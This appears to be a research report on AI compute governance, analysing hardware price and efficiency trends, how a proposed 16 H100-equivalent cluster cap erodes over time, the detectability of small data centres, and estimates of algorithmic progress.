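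Google's experience suggests that better design may keep making accelerators faster. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) disputes the "accelerator wall", the 2019 claim that after the first few generations of a specialised chip, most further gains come from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Google's systems became 3,600 times as fast over five generations while Moore's law was slowing, but a system's speed depends on the number of chips as well as the speed of each. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past growth rates will last, because lower precision and multi-die packages are short-term solutions that may soon yield less.

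### Memory

The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew by an average of 32.5% a year relative to their memory bandwidth. The ratio rose from about 5 operations per byte read on the C870 to 295 on the H100. It has since stopped rising at 16 bits, and is about the same for the B300 and about 180 for Rubin on provisional figures. 4-bit speed is still growing faster than bandwidth, even after allowing for the smaller size of 4-bit numbers.

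Much of the growth in memory came from the switch to HBM, the stacked memory that Nvidia began using in 2016. Among chips with HBM, memory size has grown by 31.8% a year and bandwidth by 26.8%. Memory size also grows unevenly. Rubin has 288 gigabytes, only slightly more than the B300, while Rubin Ultra should have 1,024. Bandwidth would rise much less, from 22 terabytes per second in Rubin to 32 in Rubin Ultra.

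### Performance per watt

Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the most efficient accelerators doubled their work per watt every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues report a faster gain of 55% a year for Nvidia's best GPUs, which again includes the gain from the arrival of matrix units. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the gain for whole data centres at 34% a year. Nearly all of it came from better chips, because cooling and power supply already wasted little energy.

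Energy efficiency has improved more slowly since matrix units arrived. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) calculates that a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 of 2016, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years and threefold in the next four. If Rubin's provisional speed and power rating hold, it would use about as much energy as the B200 for the same 16-bit work and be about three times as efficient as the B200 at 4 bits.

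### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI's price-performance study of August 2026 measures what buyers actually got for their money. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the total TPP of the chips sold by their total price:

$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i n_i \times \text{TPP}_i}{\sum_i n_i \times \text{price}_i}$$

$n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ sold in that quarter. This equals the average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by spending on that chip. In the last quarter of 2025, when the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending, the average over all chips was about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, close to the GB300's figure. Google's TPU v6e had 5.88 times the H100's performance per dollar, but it barely affected the average because it accounted for under 3% of spending.

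Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or a doubling every 1.7 years. But it grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to the H100 and H200. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. By late 2025 Blackwell chips made up nearly 80% of spending, and performance per dollar rose only 2% or 3% from the third quarter to the fourth.

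Because the data has so few steps, the result depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. Keeping the fitted curve but counting the GB300 by its 8-bit speed, which is no higher than the GB200's, also gives 40%. The 90% interval doesn't cover these kinds of choices, because Epoch AI calculated it by resampling the 12 quarterly values.

A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the 49%. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the TPP. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, which is also growth of 49% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 41% a year at 16 bits from release prices, which they could find for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. They don't adjust for inflation, and without that adjustment Epoch AI's rate is 45%.

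Google's and Amazon's chips seem much better value than Nvidia's in this study, partly because Epoch AI measures their prices differently. Nvidia sells its chips, so Epoch AI uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly kept their chips for their own use or rented them out, so Epoch AI estimates what they paid their manufacturing partners. That estimate is about $4,100 for the TPU v6e, compared with a price of $26,000 for the H100, which has similar speed. If Google had sold the TPU v6e at four times its cost, the chip would have offered 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar instead of 5.88 times.

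The difference had little effect on the average through 2025 because these chips made up a small share of spending. It could matter more in later data, since TPU shipments grew quickly in 2026. A shift of spending from Nvidia to Google would raise the average even if no chip improved.

The table below gives growth as annual factors, so 1.62 means 62% more each year. Speeds per chip, per dollar and per watt are for 16-bit arithmetic, except Epoch AI's figure per dollar, which uses TPP and spending weights.

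| Measure | All Nvidia data-centre GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | Best Nvidia GPU of each year (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | Wider range of chips (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Performance per watt | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| Memory size | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.18 |

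## What happens to a fixed H100-equivalent cap as chips improve?

A cap of 16 H100e will always allow the same rate of arithmetic, about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at 16 bits. As chips improve, reaching that rate takes fewer chips, less money and less power, so more people come to own enough hardware to do it. In 2022, it took two servers full of the best chips on sale to reach 16 H100e, and Nvidia plans to sell a single chip in 2027 that exceeds that cap.

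### Two formulas

Let $C$ be the cap and $h$ the number of H100e that one chip counts for. The number of chips an owner can have under the cap is $C/h$, rounded down:

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{C}{h} \right\rfloor$$

As chips get faster, $h$ rises and $n$ falls. The largest cluster under the cap also gets cheaper. If it costs $P_0$ today, and the performance a dollar buys grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it will cost:

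$$P_t = \frac{P_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, as Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, $g$ is 1.49 and the price halves every 1.7 years. Solving for $t$ gives the number of years until the price drops to some amount $p$:

$$t = \frac{\ln(P_0 / p)}{\ln g}$$

### Why the draft agreement uses 16

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow clusters above 16 H100e or 1,280 gigabytes of memory only in monitored facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, their servers share links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or they work on the same job. The memory limit is meant to stop people from training a model across several small clusters that each stay under the 16 H100e limit.

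The number 16 comes partly from the draft's two limits on training runs, 10^22 FLOP for monitoring and 10^24 for a ban. Scher and colleagues assume that an unmonitored owner trains in 8 bits at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. With 16 H100s, a run at the upper limit would then take:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 2 \text{ years}$$

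A run at the lower limit would take about a week, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach it easily. Reaching the higher limit would take much longer.

This reason for the cap remains largely valid as chips improve, because 16 H100e of new chips do no more arithmetic than 16 H100s. Better training methods and 4-bit training can shorten the two years somewhat. The other reasons depend on the hardware people own. Scher and colleagues wanted a cap that would hardly affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. Owning a few old games consoles would not put anyone over the cap by accident.

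They also wanted a cap that governments could enforce. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A cap of 16 is already well within that range, but they think it might have to drop to 8. A higher cap would be easier to enforce but would leave more computing power unmonitored.

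### How many chips fit

The table applies both limits to Nvidia's chips, with H100e values by TPP. The figures for Rubin and Rubin Ultra are provisional.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory (GB) | Allowed by the arithmetic limit | Allowed by the memory limit | Allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
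| B200 | 2.3 | ≈180 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B300 | 3.4 | ≈278 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rubin | 13 | 288 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Rubin Ultra | 25 | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory per H100e. An owner reaches the memory limit first with chips that have a higher ratio, and the arithmetic limit first with chips that have a lower one. The H20 has about 640 gigabytes per H100e, so its memory limit is much stricter. Thirteen H20s have nearly as much memory as 16 H100s but count as only 2 H100e. The B200 and B300 both have ratios close to 80, so the two limits allow about the same number of chips. Rubin has only 23 gigabytes per H100e, so its arithmetic limit is stricter. This will probably be true of most new chips, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory for many years.

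Nvidia's customers usually buy whole servers or racks, which makes the cap tighter in practice. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit and would be allowed. An owner could have one eight-chip H200 server but not two, because two would have 2,256 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight B200s counts as about 18 H100e, so it would have to be in a monitored facility. A rack of 72 GB200s is more than ten times over the cap, and Scher and colleagues list it as an example of a cluster their rules would cover.

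By TPP, one Rubin Ultra would exceed the cap by more than half. By its 16-bit rate, the chip would count as only about 8 H100e, so an owner could have one, but two would exceed the memory limit. Using the 16-bit rate would only delay the problem. If 16-bit speed keeps growing by 36% to 62% a year, a single chip will reach the cap of 16 H100e between about 2028 and 2031.

Once a single chip exceeds the cap, the rule restricts individual chips as well as clusters. Nobody could own even one of the newest chips outside a monitored facility, while owners of older chips could still connect several of them.

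### The falling price

The formula gives these prices, in 2025 dollars, for 16 H100e, starting from $500,000 in 2025. The first and last rows use the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate.

| Growth in performance per dollar | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 36% a year | $107,000 | $23,000 |
| 49% a year | $68,000 | $9,300 |
| 66% a year | $40,000 | $3,100 |

The ten-year figures are much less reliable than the five-year ones, because the growth rate comes from only three years of sales and its interval doesn't allow for a lasting slowdown.

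The starting price is also specific to the H100, and newer chips were already cheaper for the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025. Bit-operations weight each operation by its number of bits, as TPP does. The cap equals 2.5 × 10^17 bit-operations per second, so the chips for a cluster at the cap cost about $450,000 on average in early 2023 and $180,000 by the end of 2025.

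A small buyer would probably have paid more than $180,000, because the average mostly reflects bulk orders and excludes the servers. But the figure shows that the price of this much computing power had already fallen about 60% around the time Scher and colleagues published their draft.

Most of the price drop came after mid-2024, so a government that set a cap in early 2023 could have watched prices for more than a year and concluded that the cap was still working well.

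Part of the price is profit, which could shrink without any improvement in chips. Google pays its manufacturing partners about $70,000 for 17 TPU v6e chips, which count as just under 16 H100e. Under the 49% trend, Nvidia's customers would pay close to that for the same amount of compute in 2030. If competition forced Nvidia to accept lower margins, the price of a cluster at the cap could fall much sooner.

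To prevent this erosion, the draft would ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them, though factories could keep producing AI chips under supervision. If the ban worked, the number of chips allowed under the cap would stop falling, and the price would fall mainly through lower margins and cheaper production. The projections above apply to a cap without such a ban, or to the time before the ban takes effect. If the agreement took effect three years after the $500,000 estimate, 16 H100e would cost about $150,000 at the 49% rate.

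### Ordinary buyers come under the rule

When a cluster at the cap costs $500,000, its buyers are companies, universities and governments. At $68,000, small firms and individual research groups could afford one, and at $9,300, so could many hobbyists. None of them could do more arithmetic than the owner of 16 H100s could in 2025, but the rule would apply to far more people.

The obligations would be heavy for a small owner. Governments would have to keep a register of every chip in the covered clusters and update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count until inspectors certified its destruction. A small cluster might have to move to a larger data centre, where its owner could use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous because many people already rent chips in the cloud.

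A large enough group of gaming GPUs can already exceed the cap. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s, based on dense 8-bit integer rates. Each card therefore counts as about a third of an H100e, so 48 fit under the cap.

The draft counts hardware made for other purposes as AI chips if people can effectively repurpose it, and counts chips in the same place as one cluster. Read literally, it would require an internet café with 49 high-end gaming computers to become a monitored facility. Negotiators would presumably prevent this, since the draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex.

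Fewer gaming cards will fit under the cap as they improve, but it is hard to predict how quickly the number will fall. Gaming cards may improve more slowly than data-centre chips because they have to run in home computers and sell at prices individuals can pay. If they became 10% faster each year, 30 would fit after five years and 18 after ten. At 36% a year, the rate for AI chips in general, 10 would fit after five years and 2 after ten. The draft also asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than 1 H100e. A single gaming card would exceed that threshold after nearly 12 years at the slower rate and after less than 4 at the faster one.

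Baker and colleagues use the comparison to explain why they studied only how to monitor much larger clusters. To verify how people use a few dozen AI chips, inspectors would also have to verify that nobody secretly assembles 100 gaming GPUs. They define a large cluster as one with the power of thousands of high-end AI chips. They don't tie this definition to today's best chips, because hardware that only industry uses now may become consumer hardware later.

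Researchers disagree about how to treat gaming GPUs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They accept that some people might obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they expect the main danger to come from the most powerful models, and think controls on those could still work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on sales of personal computers and gaming GPUs as an option for governments, possibly with compulsory monitoring of some hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable anyway.

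Exempting gaming GPUs is easier to defend while it takes dozens of them to reach the cap. A room with 49 gaming GPUs is unusual, and the slow connections between them make them worse for training than 16 H100s. If three cards were enough, anyone could exceed the cap with exempt hardware, and the rule would restrict only people who bought data-centre chips.

### Smaller clusters are harder to find

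By Epoch AI's estimates, 16 H100s (16 H100e) need about 23 kilowatts, including their share of the servers' power. If performance per watt grows by 40% a year, chips released five years after the H100 will need about 4 kilowatts to provide the same computing power, and chips released ten years after it will need about 0.8, which is less than an electric kettle uses. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason for banning research into more efficient chips, since a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

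A cluster at the cap was never visible from outside, though. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre can get before inspectors can no longer find it. Their estimates are for facilities that nobody is deliberately hiding:

| Facility | Power | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building |
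| 1,000 H100e | about 1 megawatt | Little, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have similar cooling equipment |
| 100 H100e | about 0.1 megawatts | Nothing visible, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

The main evidence for the 10-megawatt level is a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found all the facilities above 10 megawatts and missed all those below, but the test included only four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

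Electricity records have a similar problem. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

The amount of cooling equipment a facility needs depends on its power use, so more efficient chips increase the computing power that can escape notice. If performance per watt improves by 40% a year, 10,000 H100e would need only about 2 megawatts after five years. After ten years, a 10-megawatt facility could hold about 290,000 H100e, nearly as much as the largest AI data centre had in June 2025. More efficient chips therefore hinder the search for large hidden data centres more than the search for clusters near the cap, which already relied on sales records, informants and inspections.

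Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to find it easier to track new chips than to find old ones. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Such tracking works for small clusters as well as large ones, although stealing chips in transit becomes more useful when a few are enough. The analysis leaves out gaming GPUs, which could be the easiest way to build a small cluster unnoticed.

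### A shrinking share of the world's supply

A government can also use a fixed amount of H100e as a quota for a whole country. Suppose a country's quota is 2 million H100e, 10% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world total doubles every year, the quota will fall to 5% of it by the end of 2026 and about 0.3% by the end of 2030. If the total triples in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks possible, the quota will fall to about 3% by the end of that year.

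The country could still do as much arithmetic as before, and for less money. It could fill its quota with 2 million H100s, 530,000 GB300s or about 160,000 Rubins. But it would keep falling further behind countries without a quota. That would suit a government that wants to preserve a lead over a rival, since the quota would become stricter every year without anyone changing it. If the quota was meant to guarantee an ally a fair share of the world's AI hardware, it would fail within a few years.

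World supply also affects how well inspectors can enforce a cap on clusters. Baker and colleagues point out that a small fraction of all AI computing power could go undetected within the monitoring's margin of error. If inspectors could account for all but 1% of the world's 20 million H100e, the missing chips would be enough for 12,500 clusters of 16 H100e. If the world had 60 million H100e, the same 1% would be enough for 37,500. Inspectors would have to become more accurate every year to keep the unexplained amount constant.

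### Other proposed limits

Two other proposals, both from 2025, set their limits in FLOP/s. Each would require a licence for clusters above a lower limit and ban clusters above a higher one. Koopmanschap and Barten list these limits as 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

The table converts these limits using the H100's 16-bit rate. The prices assume $31,250 per H100e, which is Scher and colleagues' $500,000 divided by 16. The last two columns show how long a cluster at each limit would take to become affordable for a small organisation ($500,000) and an individual ($10,000) if performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year.

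| Limit (FLOP/s) | Proposal | Rule above the limit | H100e | Price in 2025 | Years until $500,000 | Years until $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^16 | Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 | $500,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 10^17 | Miotti and colleagues | Licence | 101 | $3.2 million | 5 | 14 |
| 10^18 | Aguirre | Licence | 1,010 | $32 million | 10 | 20 |
| 10^19 | Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10,100 | $320 million | 16 | 26 |
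| 10^20 | Aguirre | Ban | 101,000 | $3.2 billion | 22 | 32 |

Nobody can forecast chip prices 30 years ahead, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact dates. Because the price falls exponentially, making a cap ten times higher delays the overlap with ordinary hardware by a fixed amount of time:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.49} \approx 5.8 \text{ years}$$

The delay is 4.5 years at one end of Epoch AI's interval and 7.5 years at the other. The highest limit in the table is over 6,000 times the lowest, but it stays out of an individual's reach for only about 22 years longer.

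A higher limit also leaves far more computing power unregulated in the meantime. Under *A Narrow Path*, a cluster of 100 H100e would not need a licence. In about four months, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, it could perform 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft agreement allows in one training run. Even the highest limit was about a third of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in June 2025.

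The choice of number format can matter more than several years of falling prices. Koopmanschap and Barten list the four limits without specifying a format. On the H100, counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones would halve the H100e values in the table. The difference is larger for newer chips. A peak rate of 10^17 FLOP/s takes 40 GB300s at 16 bits but fewer than seven at 4 bits. Epoch AI's data implies a price of about $42,000 per GB300, so if 4-bit operations are counted, the chips for a cluster at that limit would have cost around $300,000 in late 2025, about a tenth of the price in the table.

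The number format could also determine whether a single rack of Nvidia's next chips needs a licence, or whether it is legal at all. A rack of 72 Rubins does about 3 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits, which is under Aguirre's licensing limit, but about 3.6 × 10^18 at 4 bits, which is over it. A rack of 144 Rubin Ultras, which Nvidia plans for 2027, would do about 1.4 × 10^19 at 4 bits, and would be illegal if the limits in *A Narrow Path* counted those operations in full.

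## How much more AI capability does the same compute buy each year?

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls severalfold each year, though estimates of the rate vary widely. A cap of 16 H100e therefore allows more capable models every year, even though the amount of arithmetic it allows stays the same. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise such a cap, so that ordinary users stay exempt, but better training methods are a reason to lower it.

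### From a rate to a training run

A cap in H100e limits a rate, and most rules on training limit a total. Time and utilisation connect the two:

$$F = C \times R \times u \times T$$

$F$ is the total in FLOP, $C$ the size of the cluster in H100e, $R$ the peak rate of one H100, $u$ the utilisation and $T$ the length of the run in seconds.

The run times in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which is as fast as 16-bit training at the full peak rate. Somebody who trains in 16 bits at 40% utilisation needs two and a half times as long. For 16 H100s, the times are:

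| Limit in the draft | 8 bits, 50% utilisation | 16 bits, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of older models) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on any training run) | 2 years | 5 years |

The middle row shows a weak point in the cap, which makes a banned run from scratch impractically slow but does much less to prevent banned changes to an existing model. The draft bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the agreement, because many such models are already public and nobody can recall them. An owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could pass that limit in ten weeks.

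### Two ways to measure progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If training a model took 10^24 FLOP last year and training an equally good one takes a third of that now, progress was a factor of 3 per year. "Effective compute" is actual compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

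The simpler way to measure this gain is to choose a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line to those compute figures. The other way is to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and time. Both depend on estimates of training compute, since many developers don't publish the figure.

For some years the usual estimate was a factor of 3 per year, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others. They fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, apparently the same one. With updated data, the 95% interval widened to 1.5–64. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue. One critic calculated that this could make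 the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then used this formula:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $F_m$ its training compute. The constant $k$ is the capability gained from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. To separate the two, they estimated $k$ within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share methods and data, so compute explains the differences between them. The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

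$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The exponent makes the result very sensitive to $k$. Using only the Llama 2 family gives an estimate of 4 times a year, using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The central estimate was 9 when the analysis followed the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable ones.

### Catching up

Aaron Scher, first author of the draft agreement, published a much higher estimate a month after the draft. It appeared in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He applied the line-drawing method to models from 2023 to 2025, with a separate line for each level of an index of ten benchmarks. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. The average, weighted toward the levels he trusted most, was a factor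 of 57. Individual lines ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year, and many rest on fewer than seven models.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of roughly 40 times a year.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in a comment on the post that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher removed them and got 16 and 44 times. Shah withdrew that objection but kept others, including that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. He still agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up. For the year to September 2026, he forecast a fall of about 13 times for one high score on the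 index, and Scher forecast 20. Scher's overall estimate is also 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, although the draft agreement still uses 3.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Once a large model exists, a developer can train a smaller one on its outputs (distillation), and other developers know that the capability is achievable. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models where they could identify them, and Scher included them. Including them is more appropriate for a cap on small clusters, because the owner of 16 H100e would mostly be trying to copy what large developers have already done. But if an agreement stopped the training of larger models, there would eventually be nothing new to copy, and catch-up would slow.

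### Newer results, and what each holds fixed

In 2026 Epoch AI's best guess was that the efficiency of all training compute, including the stages after pretraining, grows 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI also gives a reason to doubt this estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

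Part of the explanation may be that some methods help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from this change and others exceeds 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. Most of that gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and amount of data. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude.

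*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar split. Of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, only 2.6-fold was independent of scale, or about 9% a year. If that is right, a limit on training compute also slows algorithmic progress, because methods that improve with scale stop yielding more once scale stops growing. But the evidence doesn't cover improvements in data or later stages of training very well. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

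*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular ones. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.5 over the whole sample period, but some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A factor of 61 is more than three years of progress at 3 times a year, so an inspector would need to know who is using a cluster as well as how large it is. Extra compute drove most progress at the frontier, but small models also improved greatly, because the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

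Estimates of yearly efficiency gains are lower when based on prices than on training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate that the cost of running open models falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Newer models often reason for longer, which raises their running cost but isn't counted in their training compute.

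| Source | What the estimate holds fixed | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Language-model performance after pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Score on a combined scale, without distilled models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Score on a benchmark index, with distilled models | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Epoch AI | Capability, counting all training compute | 10× | 2–50× |
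| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Prediction error at about 10^23 FLOP, mainly from changes in design | 2.23× | – |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | GPQA Diamond score and hardware price, for running a model | 3.22× | 1.54–6.75× |

The low estimates mostly leave out distillation, better data and later training, which someone with a small cluster could also use. So 3 times a year is a cautious assumption about progress when judging a cap, and 6 or 10 times may be closer to the truth. There is little evidence for anything above 20 times.

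### Sixteen H100-equivalents after three years

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $a$ each year, then after $t$ years a cluster of this size can do what $C_0$ does today:

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{a^{\,t}}$$

For 16 H100e and three years, the results are:

| Fall per year | Cluster that matches today's 16 H100e | Today's cluster that 16 H100e will match | Length of a run that takes two years today |
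|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.59 H100e | 430 H100e | 27 days |
| 6× | 0.07 H100e | 3,500 H100e | 3.4 days |
| 20× | 0.002 H100e | 128,000 H100e | 2 hours |

At 3 times a year, two of today's high-end gaming GPUs could replace the 16 H100s. At 6 times, a fraction of one GPU would be enough, provided the model fits in its memory. The last row shows the result if Scher's overall guess held for three years, which is doubtful.

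The limits on total FLOP weaken in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's ban threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, an equally capable model would fit under the ban after one year. At 20-fold a year, it would take four and a half months. At 6-fold a year, matching a model trained at the threshold today would take 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, and the developer wouldn't have to report the run.

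Progress also makes very long runs pointless, because a developer can finish sooner by waiting for better methods before starting. If efficiency triples each year, a developer facing a two-year run does best to wait about nine months and then train for eleven, which saves more than four months. A cap that relies on making runs slow therefore gives somewhat less protection than you would expect from the run times.

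### Capability gained after pretraining

Later stages of training can add a lot of capability for little compute. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, a single technique applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as if they had used about 10 times more training compute. A model trained just under the 10^24 limit could then perform like an older kind of model trained with 10^25.

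The draft's limits on training cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to run a model. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were free to download. Somebody could run a downloaded model on an unmonitored cluster, have it reason for longer or make many attempts, and get better results without any training. The cap of 16 H100e still limits how fast they can do this, but the cost per task can be low. Scher cites an experiment in which language models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

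Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, creates another gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's own parameters, so the compute used to train the larger model, or to generate examples with it, would not count towards the smaller model's total.

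### Raise the cap or lower it?

Suppose a government wants the cap to keep exempting anyone with less than $500,000 of hardware. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, the cap has to rise from 16 to 53 H100e in three years. If the government instead wants to keep the same capabilities out of unmonitored hands, the cap has to fall to 0.59 H100e at 3 times a year, or 0.07 at 6 times. The ratio between the two caps is:

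$$(1.49 \times a)^{\,t}$$

After three years, the same compute provides about 90 times as much capability at the slower rate and 710 times as much at the faster one, so no single fixed cap can serve both purposes for long.

A government could delay the choice by starting with a cap well below the dangerous level. If dangerous training initially needed 100 times as much compute as the cap allows, this margin would last 4.2 years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, and 2.6 years if it fell by a factor of 6. Scher and colleagues chose low limits partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

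Lowering the cap eventually stops working too. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. If a dangerous capability needs 100,000 H100e today and that requirement falls threefold each year, it will need fewer than 10,000 in about two years. Inspectors can't reliably find a data centre below that size from outside. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an end point at which one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute would probably be unworkable.

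### Restricting research

The draft would slow algorithmic progress by banning research on better methods for frontier AI, including better training data, and by allowing only approved methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that if only hardware were limited, capabilities would keep growing through software. They also worry that a sudden jump could come with little warning. The transformer, for example, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

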